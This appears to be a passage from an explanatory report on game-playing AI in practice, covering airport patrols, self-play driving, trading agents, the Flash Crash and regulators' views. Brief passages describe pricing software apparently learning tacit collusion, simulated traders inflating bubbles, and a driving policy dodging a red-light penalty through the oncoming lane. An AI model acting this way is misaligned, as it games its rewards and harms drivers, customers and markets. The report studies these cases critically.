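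The Concordia Contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, was a harder test. Entrants built language-model agents, which the organizers placed with unfamiliar partners in simulated negotiations and collective-action problems. The agents fell well short of cooperating reliably, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Models have improved greatly since then, but a test that consists of a single choice between two options does not measure persuasion or enforcement.

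### The missing comparison with real work

Skill carried over best when the new task resembled the old one. Success at one set of two-player text games predicted success at others, and training that encouraged step-by-step reasoning helped on exam questions that reward it. Conduct carried over less reliably, since one sentence, a teammate's example or a table of payoffs could change it. All the experiments suggest testing a system with the instructions, partners and information it will have in deployment.

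None of these tests compares the same models' results in games and in a real job. A convincing study would rank at least ten models on games, assign them at random to similar work, and check whether they rank in the same order on the job. It would also need to check whether the game ranking predicts job performance better than a general leaderboard or a short trial of the job, since either would be easier for a buyer to use.

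Online advertising auctions would be an easier place to start than trading, where luck can hide differences in skill for years. A bidder can take part in thousands of auctions a day, and the advertiser can assign them at random to different models. The study should also record the effects on other bidders and the seller, then repeat the test with many copies of each model running at once.

Existing deployments can't easily supply the missing evidence. Companies tend to choose models that already scored well on tests, so the data leave out the weak models that account for much of a high rank correlation. Companies also give their systems different instructions, tools and supervision, so one firm's agent may earn more than another's for reasons other than the model's skill.

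## Game-playing methods put to practical use

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using game theory to plan patrols in August 2007, twelve years before Pluribus. Developers have since applied methods from games to video compression, driving and trading, sometimes reusing an algorithm and sometimes only a way of describing the problem. The clearest gains came on tasks with no adversary.

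### Airport patrols

An attacker who watches an airport for long enough can learn a regular patrol schedule, and Tambe, Jain and colleagues (2012) describe predictability as a key weakness of human schedulers. The Los Angeles police use a program called ARMOR to randomize the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the dog patrols inside its terminals. ARMOR models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. In this game, the attacker knows how often the police visit each place, but not where they will be today.

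Suppose one dog team has to guard two terminals. An attacker gains 8 by striking Terminal A while it is unguarded, gains 4 by striking Terminal B while it is unguarded, and loses 4 if caught at either. If the team tosses a coin each morning to choose a terminal, an attack on A is worth ½ × 8 − ½ × 4 = 2 on average. If the team spends 60% of its days at A, an attack on either terminal is worth 0.8 on average. If it spent any more time at A, an attack on B would be worth more than 0.8.

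The real program, ARMOR, allows for several types of attacker with different aims, and an attacker's gain need not equal the police's loss. Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (2009) that it calculates the probabilities with DOBSS, the fastest known solver for such games at the time, and that officers can override the schedule. Sandholm had helped develop the theory behind these games in a 2006 paper with Vincent Conitzer. ARMOR doesn't learn by self-play, and it avoids most of the problems that extra players cause because it has only one defender, who commits first.

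According to Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009), the airport's own security experts supplied the information on which ARMOR bases its calculations. The experts therefore used their judgement to turn a real problem into a game with clear payoffs, which Sandholm and Brown later called the major challenge. Wrong payoffs can lead to a poor plan. If the attacker in the example actually values B at 8 and A at 4, an attack on B is worth 3.2 under the 60% plan, and the police would have done better to choose between A and B by tossing a coin.

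The US Federal Air Marshals adopted a related program, IRIS, in 2009, and Tambe and colleagues list a third, PROTECT, which schedules Coast Guard patrols. These adoptions are good evidence that security agencies find the approach useful. Showing that it prevents attacks is much harder, because attacks on airports are so rare that we would learn very little from comparing the number before and after 2007.

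### The companies that licensed the poker research

Sandholm founded two companies to put the poker research to use. Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2019 that Strategic Machine was applying it to poker, gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot to defence and intelligence. The poker-specific code written for Pluribus was barred from defence work, but the older technology it was built on was allowed.

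Strategy Robot had a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, according to public records cited in a *Wired* report that Slashdot quotes in *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*. Sandholm told *Wired* that the technology could handle simulated decisions such as where to place military units, but he declined to discuss specific projects. The Pentagon agency involved declined to comment.

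The contract shows that the army was willing to pay for the work, but not what the software achieved. Sandholm and Brown had described the techniques behind Libratus as "largely domain independent", according to Carnegie Mellon University. That claim is about where the algorithms can run, and they could run on a military simulation without giving good advice about a war. Without published results, outsiders cannot compare the companies' software with what their customers used before.

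### Problems without an opponent

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by self-play, and its successor MuZero did so without being given the rules. Both combine a neural network, which suggests promising moves, with a search that looks ahead. DeepMind later used the same combination on problems without an opponent.

Game-playing methods have been used to find ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, in fewer steps. The school method for two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49. In 2022, DeepMind turned the search for better methods into a one-player game for its AlphaTensor system. The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that describes the whole calculation, and each move subtracts the part that one multiplication can account for. The game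 ends when only zeros remain, so a shorter game gives a method with fewer multiplications. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even.

AlphaDev (2023) builds short computer programs one instruction at a time and scores them on correctness and speed. It found a way to sort three items with 17 instructions instead of 18. Its sorting routines are now part of a standard library for the programming language C++. DeepMind reported the routines were up to 70% faster on short lists, but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

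DeepMind used MuZero itself to compress YouTube videos. A video encoder has to choose how heavily to compress each frame, and data used on an early frame isn't available for a later one. DeepMind trained MuZero to make these choices as a game against itself, which it won by compressing a video better than in its recent attempts. On part of YouTube's live traffic, MuZero reduced data by an average of 4% at similar quality.

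These are some of the best-measured practical results from game-playing research, in large part because there is no opponent. A video doesn't change in response to the encoder, and anyone can check a multiplication method exactly. But the results don't show that game-playing methods are the best tool even for these problems. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used a different search method to beat one of its records for 5×5 matrices. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has language models write and revise programs, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

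### Cars that learn from other simulated cars

Driving is a better test of the multi-agent argument because other drivers do respond. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated town, and one neural network controls them all. Each road user earns rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions, running red lights and sudden braking. The full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

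The researchers randomized how much each road user cared about each reward. Most of the drivers are reasonably sensible, but some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. A simulated driver knows its own priorities but not anyone else's, so it can't count on others to behave as it would. This variety may help explain why the approach did better with outsiders than DORA did in Diplomacy. Roads also have conventions that Diplomacy lacks, since every driver can learn where to be from the reward for staying in lane.

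Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the trained policy (the network that chooses each action) on three outside driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of them. It beat the best specialized system on each. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged the policy at fault in only five, all in Waymax. Many of the others happened because a scenario began with two road users already overlapping.

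These tests provide little evidence of how the policy would perform around human drivers, because most of the other cars in nuPlan and Waymax follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed mainly from the gap to the vehicle ahead. In Waymax, these cars follow paths taken by human drivers, but their reactions still come from the formula.

In a longer simulation, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers. But all the other road users were copies of the same policy, set to put safety first, so the result resembles DORA's success among copies of itself.

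### An attempt to repeat the result

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), a team in Tartu, Estonia, tried to build a similar system for the city's streets. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained two networks on a detailed map of Tartu. Each was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and received far less training.

| Policy | Simulated driving experience (years) | CARLA driving score (out of 100) | Waymax collision rate |
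|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gigaflow | 9,500 | 93 | 0.43% |
| Tartu, Transformer network | 57 | 29 | 2.20% |
| Tartu, Deep Sets network | 630 | 30 | 4.32% |

The lower scores could be due to the smaller networks, the shorter training or the different map, so they don't show that Gigaflow's result was a fluke. The specific failures are more informative. The simulator penalized cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only their own side of the road, and the Transformer policy sometimes drove around it in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA defines a violation differently.

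The team also tested 63 situations in which a car on a main road and another on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, although the stop line was on the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one case. The policy had learned a reliable way to avoid hitting copies of itself, but it had almost nothing to do with right of way. Human drivers would expect the car on the side road to wait.

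The lemonade sellers had the same problem, but here a mismatch can kill somebody. The Tartu team had not rewarded cars for giving way, partly because they couldn't find a general rule for telling whether a car had done so. They suggest adding human driving data, as the developers of Diplodocus did with human games. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It adds a reward for driving in ways that are likely according to a model trained on human data.

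### From the simulator to the road

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did all their work in simulation and warned against drawing conclusions about real roads from it. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports that real-world use of simulator-trained driving policies remains limited. Most of these policies depend on information that only a simulator can supply, and on how the simulated car responds to the controls. The Tartu team ran into the second problem even in simulation, where their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training included random, hidden variations in how strongly a car steered and accelerated.

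The carmaker Xiaomi has gone further, putting a policy called DriveRL on a small fleet of cars and demonstrating it on a crowded city street (Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues, *DriveZero*, 2026). Its researchers trained this version with self-play because simulated cars that follow a formula don't respond as real drivers do. They published a video but no crash rate or distance driven, so the demonstration shows that such a policy can control a real car, but not how safely.

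DriveRL also raises doubts about how much self-play contributes to test scores. The version tested on nuPlan trained without self-play, among recorded and formula-driven traffic, and scored 94.25 on the set of scenarios where Gigaflow had scored 93.80. Adding self-play made little difference. The Xiaomi team attribute this to the test itself, in which the other cars follow the formula, so skill at dealing with more natural drivers isn't rewarded. If they are right, the standard tests can't measure the main advantage self-play is supposed to offer.

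Self-driving lorries may soon provide more evidence about self-play. PlusAI (2026) says it trains its driving system with self-play, then uses a separate safety layer to check each planned path for collisions. The safety layer is a sensible precaution, but it means that a good safety record couldn't be credited to self-play alone.

### Thinking longer before acting

Poker and Go programs play much better if they can spend time on the position in front of them instead of relying only on what they learned in training. That lesson has probably had more influence than any of the algorithms above. In a 2024 TED talk, Brown said that letting a poker program spend 20 seconds on a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

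Brown had already helped develop OpenAI's o1, one of the first language models trained to reason at length before answering. In the Latent Space interview, Brown compared the development of such models to that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program. AlphaGo first learned from human games, as language models learn from internet text. It then searched through possible moves during play, much as reasoning models work through a problem. Self-play took it and its successors far beyond human level. In 2025, Brown saw no equivalent of this last stage for language models and doubted that self-play could simply be applied to them, because most of what they do, unlike Go, is not a two-player zero-sum game.

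Only the general idea carried over. A Go program examines positions that the rules allow, while a reasoning model writes out steps in words, often with no rules to say which steps are valid. Brown also said that a model has to be fairly capable before extra thinking helps, and doubted that GPT-2 would have gained much. He added that a model that never learned someone's date of birth can't work it out by thinking longer, and that longer thinking costs more and slows research, since an experiment with a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks.

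It is hard to say how much poker research influenced o1. Brown is well placed to know, but is also describing their own career. Other researchers were pursuing similar ideas, and Brown told Latent Space that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had been more optimistic than Brown about how soon reasoning models would work.

DriveRL is a more literal example of search at decision time. Before acting, it can sample up to 64 possible controls, simulate each for five steps and estimate how well the drive would continue from there. It replaces its usual choice only if another scores better by a set margin. Sampling 64 controls raised the average nuPlan score from 93.01 to 93.57, while sampling eight raised it by only 0.11. These gains are tiny compared with those in poker, but the policy was already close to the maximum score of 100.

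The search also assumes that other drivers will keep turning and accelerating roughly as they are now, whatever DriveRL does. Pluribus, by contrast, let its simulated opponents choose among several ways of continuing. DriveRL's simplification may do little harm over such a short period, but it would work poorly for planning a merge that depends on another driver slowing down.

### When there are too many hidden possibilities

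Pluribus had only 1,326 possible hands to plan for. Brown contrasted this with Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. Brown put the number of possible arrangements close to 40 factorial (40 × 39 × 38 × ... × 1), which is about $8\times10^{47}$. Many of the pieces are identical, so the number of distinguishable arrangements is closer to $10^{33}$. A computer checking a billion of these per second would still need more than a million times the age of the universe to check them all.

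Brown concluded that such games need different methods, and researchers have found some that work. DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego in 2022 without searching during play. In November 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a program that was far better than the best human players. They combined self-play with a new form of search, and training cost only a few thousand dollars. The number of hidden possibilities therefore limits the methods behind Pluribus, but not game-playing AI in general.

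Stratego is still a two-player zero-sum game with fixed pieces and complete rules. In a market with just 100 other traders, each planning to buy, sell or wait, there are $3^{100}$ (about $5\times10^{47}$) possible combinations of plans. In a real market, the number of traders is also unknown. Brown now thinks improving general reasoning is more valuable than extending the poker techniques to one game after another.

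### Poker researchers on the stock exchange

The best public evidence of poker methods in live trading comes from EquiLibre, a Prague firm that Martin Schmid founded with two former DeepMind colleagues. Schmid told Charles University in an interview that the firm had a neural network running on the New York Stock Exchange, trained "with algorithms similar to those we used for poker". EquiLibre reached the exchange in early 2024 through a partner. John Cogman, chief investment officer of the trading firm Tower Research Capital, confirmed the partnership to Bloomberg.

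The Recursive's *EquiLibre Technologies raises Series A at EUR438M valuation* reports that EquiLibre's agents trade billions of dollars a day in US shares and that the firm claims never to have had a losing month. EquiLibre has not published performance data to support this. If the claim is true, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a trader with an even chance of profit each month would get through two years without a loss about once in 17 million attempts. But steady profits are common among firms that make huge numbers of small, fast trades. The large American trading firm Virtu disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. EquiLibre's record would therefore show that it runs a good trading operation, but not that poker methods are the reason.

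EquiLibre also said it was the first company to use reinforcement-learning agents live on major financial markets, according to Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers land record Creandum funding to scale AI agents for Nasdaq* (2026). Whether this is true depends on what counts as an agent, since JPMorgan said in 2017 that it was using reinforcement learning to carry out clients' share orders in Europe.

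It is also unclear what EquiLibre brought from poker to trading. The Recursive reports that its agents learn from historical and live market data. An agent trained on past prices learns to trade in a fixed environment, as the small trader does, unless its developers add a model of how others respond. EquiLibre may have such a model, but it hasn't said so. Judging by its public statements, it more likely brought over reinforcement learning and experienced people than Pluribus-style equilibrium search.

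In StrictlyVC's *Feds lift Anthropic export restrictions*, Schmid explains that trading suits the method because scoring is "super simple", since the score is just the money the agent makes. Total profit is a simple score, but much of the profit on any one trade is luck. A firm that trades thousands of times a day can average out that luck far sooner than one that trades once a day.

Schmid also told Charles University that lasting profits come from removing inefficiencies, and that this benefits everyone. This can be true, but the learning traders in Dou and colleagues' simulations earned extra profits by trading less aggressively, which left prices less accurate. A regulator can't tell from profits alone whether traders are removing inefficiencies or limiting their trading in this way.

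Nobody appears to have made a similar public claim about the methods behind Diplodocus or Cicero. Both programs depend on records of human play, and Cicero also depends on private negotiation. An anonymous exchange has no obvious counterpart to either the records or the negotiation.

### Nasdaq's adjustable waiting time

The exchange operator Nasdaq uses reinforcement learning for a much narrower purpose. Since 2018 it has offered an order type called M-ELO, for investors who want to trade large amounts at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. If buyers are offering $10.00 and sellers are asking $10.02, an M-ELO trade happens at $10.01. Both sides must wait before trading, which discourages very fast traders hoping to profit from a price change in the next few milliseconds. By 2023 the wait was 10 milliseconds, according to *Nasdaq gets SEC nod for first exchange AI-driven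 order type*.

If a fixed wait is too short, patient investors may trade just before the price moves against them, and if it is too long, they miss trades they would have liked. Dynamic M-ELO, which the SEC approved in September 2023, adjusts the wait for each stock during the day. Nasdaq (2023) says its model uses more than 140 factors.

In testing, the new version did more than 30% better on a combined measure that included fill rates (the share of an order that trades), according to Markets Media's *Nasdaq ready to roll out its first AI powered order type*. After the full launch in 2024, Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, reported 20% more volume and a 20% better fill rate (Basar, 2024, *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*). These are the company's own figures, and a comparison over time can't separate the effect of the new wait from other changes in the market. Nasdaq could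 have isolated the effect of the wait by assigning stocks at random to the old and new versions.

The system does not appear, from these descriptions, to treat the market as a game. It observes conditions and adjusts one setting, without predicting how particular traders will respond. The exchange is also unusual in that it writes the rules instead of competing under them. Choosing a waiting time that attracts patient investors and discourages fast ones is a small mechanism design problem, and the exchange uses reinforcement learning to tune that time.

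### What the successes have in common

Developers had the most success when they knew the rules, could simulate an action's results, and could measure what they wanted. The cases differ in how fully they meet these conditions.

| Use | Are the rules known? | Can developers simulate it? | What can they measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport patrols | Only as experts model them | Only within the model | Not the attacks prevented |
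| Faster algorithms | Completely | Exactly | Steps or running time |
| Video compression | Completely | Exactly, by running the encoder | Data used at a given quality |
| Driving | Mostly | Cars fairly well, people poorly | Test scores, and crashes after many miles |
| Nasdaq's waiting time | Yes, Nasdaq sets them | Partly, from past orders | Fill rates |
| Trading for profit | For orders, but not for other traders | Poorly for large orders | Profit, with a lot of luck |

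The pattern is plausible, but it comes almost entirely from projects that somebody chose to publicize. Suppose 40 teams apply game-playing methods to practical problems, four succeed, and only those four publish. A reader sees four successes in four attempts. All four teams may credit a good simulator, but if the other 36 had one too, that doesn't explain why these four succeeded and the others failed. Researchers need to know about the failures to find out which conditions matter.

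That makes the Tartu study useful despite its system's low scores. It reports the system's failures and traces many of them to particular causes, such as a stop line that covers only one lane.

Trading firms have reasons to hide successes as well as failures, since a profitable method loses value once competitors copy it. When the Charles University interviewer asked how well EquiLibre was doing, Schmid replied that they couldn't give all the details. Both the lack of published results from trading firms and the few claims they do make are therefore weak evidence about whether game-playing methods work in trading.

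## What live markets, surveys and regulators report

Trading firms can keep their results private, but regulators can demand their records. After US share prices briefly collapsed on 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, officials used such records to reconstruct the trading almost second by second. The crash is still one of the best-documented cases of trading programs worsening a fall in prices by reacting to one another.

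### The Flash Crash

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, published their joint account of the May 6 crash in September 2010. Markets were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in price. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

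The company sold the contracts using a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts earlier that year.

Trading volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

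Every resale counted as volume. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the selling program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders pass another 20,000 back and forth in that first minute, the program sells 3,600 instead, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared.

The E-mini fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had stopped trading because of the sudden price moves, and the only remaining offers to buy some shares were placeholders at about a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' value minutes earlier.

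No program had to malfunction for this to happen. The selling program sold as instructed, the fast traders kept their holdings small, and the systems designed to be cautious stopped when prices looked wrong. Testing any one of them on the previous day's prices would probably not have revealed the danger.

### The dispute over its cause

CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected to the focus on the fund company, pointing out that the company's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while they were being carried out. By the officials' count, the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the pause began, so it sold more than half of its total while prices were recovering. The size of the order therefore can't fully explain the fall in prices.

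In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues used records of individual accounts to show that high-frequency traders behaved on the day of the crash much as they had on the three previous days. This is evidence against the idea that they suddenly changed strategy. They habitually held very small positions, which is harmless on an ordinary day but meant they couldn't absorb a large sale.

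When E-minis become cheaper than the shares they represent, traders normally buy E-minis and sell the shares, which spreads selling pressure across both markets. In a 2019 paper, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that this link broke down shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. On the day of the flash crash, 6 May 2010, Sarao's program had placed large sell orders and kept changing their prices so that they would not be filled, which made it look as though more people wanted to sell. The authorities said these orders contributed to the crash, but the program was switched off shortly before the steepest fall, and Sarao had used similar methods on many days without a crash.

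These explanations are partly compatible. A large order, misleading orders and nervous traders may all have been needed to cause the crash, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them to find out. The records are strong evidence of how the programs interacted but much weaker evidence of what would have prevented the crash.

### German petrol stations

German petrol prices allow better comparisons, because the country has thousands of small local markets. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the competition authority. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, and Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues (2020) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

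The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at around the same time. They then compared margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost.

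| Stations in the local market | Which stations adopted | Effect on margins |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No clear change |
| Two | One of them | No clear change |
| Two | Both | About 28% higher |
| Three | Some of them | No clear change |
| Three | All of them | Higher |

If a station earns 8 cents per litre over the wholesale cost, a 28% increase in that margin adds a little over 2 cents. The software seems to have changed how stations competed. If it had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without local competitors should have gained too, but they did not.

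Margins started rising about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues interpreted the delay as the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. But managers could instead have noticed that price cuts no longer won customers and changed the settings themselves. Competing stations may even have bought their programs from the same supplier, which would be more like sharing a consultant than having two programs learn independently.

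Stations also choose when to adopt the software, perhaps because they expect local conditions to change. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from that of the brand's other stations, since a decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on one town's traffic. This helps, but it fails if headquarters changed its general pricing policy at the same time. A new policy could also alter the same three habits the researchers used to detect the software.

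### What older software can tell us

The programs in the Flash Crash mostly followed fixed rules, and the petrol software appeared years before language models could act as agents, so we can't estimate from either case how often current AI systems will destabilize a market or keep prices high. Both cases show that programs can cause harm together without being very capable, and the petrol study suggests that the collusion seen in simulations may also occur in real markets.

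Newer systems might interact differently. A language model that takes several seconds to decide is too slow to play a meaningful part in a 14-second round of hot-potato trading. But it can read the news, which the fund company's selling program could not, so thousands of copies could respond to the same false report.

### Language models trading real money

In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade by themselves for about 17 days in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models traded contracts that follow the prices of six cryptocurrencies, and could borrow to take larger positions. They all had the same instructions and market data.

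| Model | Return |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together the models lost about 28% of their money. Their ranking, which attracted a lot of attention, is very weak evidence of skill because it comes from one short contest. DeepSeek had more than doubled its money about a week before the end, and the contest would have had a different winner if it had stopped then.

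Suppose each account's value typically moves by 10% a day, which is plausible when a trader borrows heavily to buy cryptocurrency. Over 17 days, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 41% in returns. If six traders with no skill made independent bets, the best of them would gain about 52% on average, so a winning return of 22% is unremarkable. A skilled trader who gained an extra 0.5% a day would need about 1,600 days for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

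The six accounts weren't independent, because the models traded the same coins over the same period. This also makes their combined loss weaker evidence that language models were bad traders, since one unlucky period may have hurt them all.

Nof1 held another round in November and December 2025, this time with contracts on US technology shares. Eight models each had four accounts, with different instructions for each. An unreleased version of Grok came first with an average gain of about 12%, and all the others, including Qwen, lost money on average. The market and model versions had changed, so this round is a poor test of whether the first ranking was correct, but it doesn't support the idea that Qwen had a lasting advantage.

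The models' trading habits are easier to study than their returns, because each model made many decisions. In the first round, Gemini traded more than five times as often as Qwen, and Claude rarely bet on a price falling. While preparing, Nof1 found that models misread lists of prices when the newest came first, even though the instructions stated the order. It then put the oldest first. A mistake like this could lose a customer money even if the model was good at forecasting.

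The models in Alpha Arena hardly affected one another's results, because each account was far too small to move the price of bitcoin. In one format of the second round, models could see how the others were doing, which could have influenced their decisions. Otherwise, each model faced the forecasting problem of a small trader. Researchers could measure interaction by giving the models enough money to move prices in a small market, but the experiment might then cause other people trading there to lose money.

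All of these models are now old, and newer ones may well trade better. But any model tested over a few weeks would have the same statistical problem.

### How many firms let agents trade

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, surveyed firms about AI in 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which asked about agents. Of the 105, 80% had deployed at least one agent, but most agents had limited authority.

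| What firms had deployed | Share of full respondents |
|---|---:|
| Agents that support human decisions | 80% |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

The last figure represents about two firms. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting plans for the following year. Coding and office work were much more common uses.

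The firms reported their own answers, and the regulators cautioned that the results describe the participants rather than the whole industry. The survey also counts firms rather than trades, so if one of the few firms with autonomous agents were a large market maker, its agents could affect far more than 2% of trading.

The 2026 figures for agents are also hard to compare with earlier surveys. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. That is a share of uses, while the 2026 figures are shares of firms, so comparing them can't show whether autonomy has risen or fallen. A firm with 50 uses of AI that let only one act alone would still count fully towards the number of firms with autonomous agents.

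Surveys outside Britain vary even more. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a global survey in which more than half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had gone beyond a pilot. The law firm thought many of the 21% were probably young technology companies with products for narrow, repeatable tasks. The 21% figure may be consistent with the British figure of 80%, since a firm can report having an agent when all it has is a coding assistant.

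Large trading firms also appear cautious. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). This presumably refers to newer AI agents, since automated programs have placed orders on exchanges for decades. Whether a firm lets AI trade by itself depends heavily on what counts as AI, as EquiLibre's account of its own trading agents shows.

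Traders interviewed in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while because an agent could go rogue and because human relationships are valuable. Both reasons are plausible, especially for large bond trades that people still arrange by talking to each other. But traders have an obvious interest in believing them, and relationships matter much less on an anonymous exchange.

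Firms may depend on the same few suppliers even if no agent places an order. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the British survey considered highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. Three companies accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. A fault at one supplier could therefore affect many banks at once. A model's incorrect assessment of a company could do the same if human traders at several banks relied on it.

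### Agents in customers' accounts

Ordinary investors can give agents more freedom than most banks do. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, began letting customers connect AI agents that trade shares, and it soon added options. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists similar products from Public in March and from Coinbase and SoFi in June. A survey of regulated firms could easily miss these agents because they belong to customers.

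On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent 13 questions to SEC chairman Paul Atkins and requested answers by 31 July. They asked when an AI agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether existing rules can protect customers. Robinhood treats the agents as outside tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit, and its terms make customers responsible for the agents' trades. The lawmakers worried that brokers could use this arrangement to avoid their usual duties.

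They also asked the SEC to revisit a proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it made in 2023 and withdrew in 2025. The proposal was meant to stop brokers from using such software to put their own interests ahead of their customers'. The letter also raised herding, which is a different problem because an agent can serve its owner faithfully and still make the same trade as thousands of others.

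The effect would depend on how heavily the stock is traded. Suppose 20,000 customers' agents each buy $1,000 of the same stock on the same day, $20 million in total. If the stock has $200 million of daily trading, that is 10% of the volume. If these purchases together have the same effect as the single large buyers Sato and Kanazawa measured in Tokyo, the price would move by about 27% of a typical day's movement. For a stock with $10 billion of daily trading, the square-root rule gives about 4%. Agents at small brokers are therefore more likely to disturb little-traded stocks than the whole market, unless their buying attracts other buyers.

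Nobody outside the brokers and AI companies can easily check how similar the agents' orders are. A broker sees its own customers' trades but may not know which model produced them, and the AI company may not see whether a suggestion became an order.

### What regulators have concluded

Warnings about widely shared models predate the current agents. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to 2025, warned repeatedly that too many firms might come to rely on the same few models or data sources. The Bank of England's statements show how its judgement developed as agents became more capable.

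In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) warned that trading firms' AI models could threaten financial stability by amplifying shocks or colluding without being detected. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system. He imagined "deep trading agents" that people might not fully understand. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* also reports his warning that heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong. Much of Hall's reasoning was about systems that firms might build.

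In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), one of the committee's concerns was that models could learn that they profit from market stress and then act to make it more likely. In later simulations by Dou and colleagues, planning traders created bubbles and then sold, which illustrates how something similar could arise.

On 15 October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports Hall saying that the Bank's job was to monitor whether AI use was growing as expected and whether it had missed a new risk. The Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the accusation in April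 2026, pointing to its simulations of herding.

Both sides had a point. The Bank was clearly doing more than waiting, but it can't learn from a simulation how many agents are trading or which models they use. The British survey, published that October, supplied only part of that information.

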